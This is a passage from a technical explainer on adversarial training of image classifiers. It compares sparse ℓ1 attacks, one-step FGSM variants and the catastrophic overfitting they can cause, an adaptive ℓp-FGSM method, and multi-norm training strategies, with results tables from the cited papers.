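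These results only partly fit the hypothesis. Moving a fixed number of coordinates worked when that number was 154, and moving a random number failed when it never exceeded 20. The three successful runs all moved 150 or more coordinates in at least some steps, while the two failures never moved more than 31. Training may therefore need some dense steps more than it needs variation in the number of coordinates. But the runs also differ in network, budget and number of steps, so five results aren't enough to settle this.

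SLIDE is usually a weaker attack when each step changes more than 1% of the coordinates, and Croce and Hein attribute the lower robustness of the model trained at 5% to this.

### Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD

For training, Croce and Hein used the single-budget version of ℓ1-APGD and started it with 5% of the coordinates instead of 20%. In a run this short, the attack adjusts its sparsity and step size after every step.

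The resulting model classified 87.1% of clean images correctly and 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12. The next best model in the comparison reached 51.9%, but it was also trained to resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which is harder. The gap of about ten points between the first model and the one trained on 5% SLIDE is better evidence for the attack.

Tramèr and Boneh's remedy also looks slightly weaker than Croce and Hein's. Their ℓ1 model kept 66.2% accuracy at a budget of 7.84, while Croce and Hein's kept 70.6% at a budget of 8 under stronger attacks. The models' architectures differ, so the training attack may not account for all of this difference.

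Even training with ℓ1-APGD may cause a little overfitting. At a budget of 12, five older attacks combined left this model with 59.7% accuracy, 0.6 points less than ℓ1-AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein suspect that the model has adapted slightly to ℓ1-APGD, the main attack in ℓ1-AutoAttack.

Researchers have continued to look for ways to train against sparse attacks with less compute. *σ-zero* (2024), which introduced the ℓ0 attack of that name, cites 2023 work by Jiang, Liu and colleagues on stable and efficient ℓ1 training. For ℓ0, one-step training had produced a model with no robustness to stronger attacks, and Zhong and colleagues argue that fast training requires a smoother loss.

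### When one-step ℓ∞ training collapses

The sign step makes one-step training attractive in ℓ∞. Training on FGSM takes two gradient computations per image, while training on a ten-step attack takes eleven. However, FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses accuracy against multi-step attacks.

Mehouachi and Jabari compare one-step methods on ImageNet. RS-FGSM takes the FGSM step from a random starting point, and N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. Their method, ℓp-FGSM, replaces the sign step with a step based on a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, with the same budget in training and testing.

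| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Plain FGSM did as well as the other methods at 2/255 but collapsed at 6/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 48.50% at 4/255 and 48.55% at 6/255, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the collapse.

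An attack that is easy to optimise on a fixed model can be a poor one to train on. ℓ∞ training still has an advantage, because a few sign steps are usually enough, whereas ℓ1 training has failed with both 10 and 50 steps.

### Training with a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Mehouachi and Jabari, who blame the collapse on concentrated gradients, measure the concentration with a participation ratio. They adapted it from quantum mechanics, where it describes how widely an electron's state is spread:

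PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

The ratio is 1 if only one coordinate of the gradient is nonzero and d if all d coordinates have equal magnitude. For the earlier example, g = (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1), it is 3.24/1.16 ≈ 2.8, so the gradient is about as spread out as one with 2.8 nonzero entries of equal magnitude.

This ratio determines the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector through cos θ = √(PR₁/d). When θ is large, the sign step makes full-size changes to many coordinates that hardly affect the loss. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that this mismatch leaves the model vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

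Their remedy is to choose p separately for each image, using a smaller p when the gradient is more concentrated. They write the rule in terms of the dual exponent q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1:

q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH, with τ = cos((1 − β)θ).

The user sets β, roughly the fraction by which the angle should shrink. The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is distributed. It is the average of −log ρᵢ over all coordinates, minus the entropy −Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁.

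In the example, θ is about 33 degrees and ΔH is about 0.50. With β = 0.1, the rule gives q ≈ 1.07 and p ≈ 15. For a budget of 0.1, the steepest-ascent formula gives the step (0.096, −0.092, 0.088, −0.082) instead of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The coordinate with the smallest gradient moves 18% less, and the angle to the gradient falls to about 30 degrees.

Choosing p adaptively removes the need to find one value that works everywhere. In experiments with a fixed p and a budget of 8/255, training was stable at low values such as 2 and 4, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. Training on CIFAR-100 collapsed at p = 16 and above, while training on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, remained stable at higher values than on CIFAR-10. The adaptive version didn't collapse during 200 epochs on either CIFAR dataset.

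The same theory may explain why random noise helps. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that adding noise to a gradient raises its participation ratio with high probability if the noise is much larger than many of the gradient's small entries. Noise smaller than every entry tends to lower the ratio slightly.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than it looks from the ImageNet table. Mehouachi and Jabari took the figures for the other three methods from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the lead of two to three points. In a separate CIFAR-10 benchmark, their method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best one-step methods. That version added a noisy start and an extra loss term, although the paper presents the method as an alternative to noise.

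As in the experiments with a fixed p, shorter perturbations could also explain the result. In the example, the new step has a Euclidean length of 0.179 instead of 0.2. Comparing it with a sign step of the same length would show whether the better angle or the smaller perturbation prevents the collapse.

### Is ℓ2 training less prone to collapse?

Mehouachi and Jabari say the collapse occurs mainly in ℓ∞. But their stable ℓ2 run had a budget of about 0.125, only a quarter of the usual 0.5, and their run with p = 2 and a budget of 8/255 used perturbations about one-sixteenth of the usual length.

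FGSM training is also stable in ℓ∞ when the budget is small enough, as it was on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. The ℓ2 results may therefore reflect the small budget more than the norm, and a stable run at 0.125 is a poor reason to trust one-step training at the usual ℓ2 budget. A one-step ℓ2 run at 0.5 would be a fairer test.

### Training on several norms at once

A model trained against attacks in one norm often has little robustness to attacks in another, so some researchers train on several norms. Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies, both of which attack each image in every norm. Worst-case training then uses only the perturbation with the highest loss, while average training uses all of them. With either strategy, computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

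Some loss of robustness may be unavoidable even with perfect attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with two labels, −1 and +1. One coordinate usually equals the label, and each of the others is a tiny multiple η of the label plus random noise. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the sign of the first coordinate, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can flip the sign of the mean of every other coordinate. No model can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

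The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. Models trained separately for each norm kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks at 2000/255, so a model that matched both would keep 66.2% against an attacker who can choose either norm. Worst-case training reached 61.1% and average training 59.4%.

When adversarial training combines attacks in several norms, a weak attack in one norm leaves the model less robust than a stronger one would. Suppose the highest possible loss for an image is 2.0 in ℓ1 and 1.5 in ℓ∞. If the ℓ∞ attack reaches 1.5 but the ℓ1 attack reaches only 1.2, worst-case training uses the ℓ∞ perturbation, and the model never learns to resist the more damaging ℓ1 one. Average training still includes the weak ℓ1 perturbation, but its lower loss usually gives it less influence on the update.

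Maini and colleagues had to compensate for such imbalances manually. On MNIST, they trained with an ℓ1 budget of 12 but tested at 10, and gave the ℓ1 attack more restarts in worst-case training. They stopped that run after four epochs because further training favoured ℓ∞ robustness. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the ℓ2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3 for both strategies.

Their alternative, multi steepest descent, combines the three norms in a single attack. At each iteration, it takes one step in each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. All three steps use the same gradient, so 50 iterations need 50 gradients, plus extra forward passes to compare the losses. The separate attacks used in the other two strategies need 140 gradients.

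The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The last column counts an image as correct only if every attack in every norm failed.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst case | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
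| Average | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Worst-case training trailed multi steepest descent by 13.6 points in ℓ1 and by about three points in each of the other norms. We would expect this if the ℓ1 attack too rarely produced the highest loss. Average training did well in ℓ1 but fell behind in ℓ∞.

Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune. In a search over step sizes on MNIST, about 40% of its runs kept more than 50% accuracy under four attacks across the three norms, while only 10% of the worst-case runs exceeded 40% accuracy. The user still has to balance the norms by adjusting their step sizes, which worked for multi steepest descent but didn't help the other two strategies.

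Average training and multi steepest descent used the same kind of random-k step that had failed when Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1 alone. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations as well may have prevented the failure by exposing the models to dense changes. When Croce and Hein retested multi steepest descent, it kept only 46.5% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, so its accuracy against all three norms together must be slightly below the published 47.0%.
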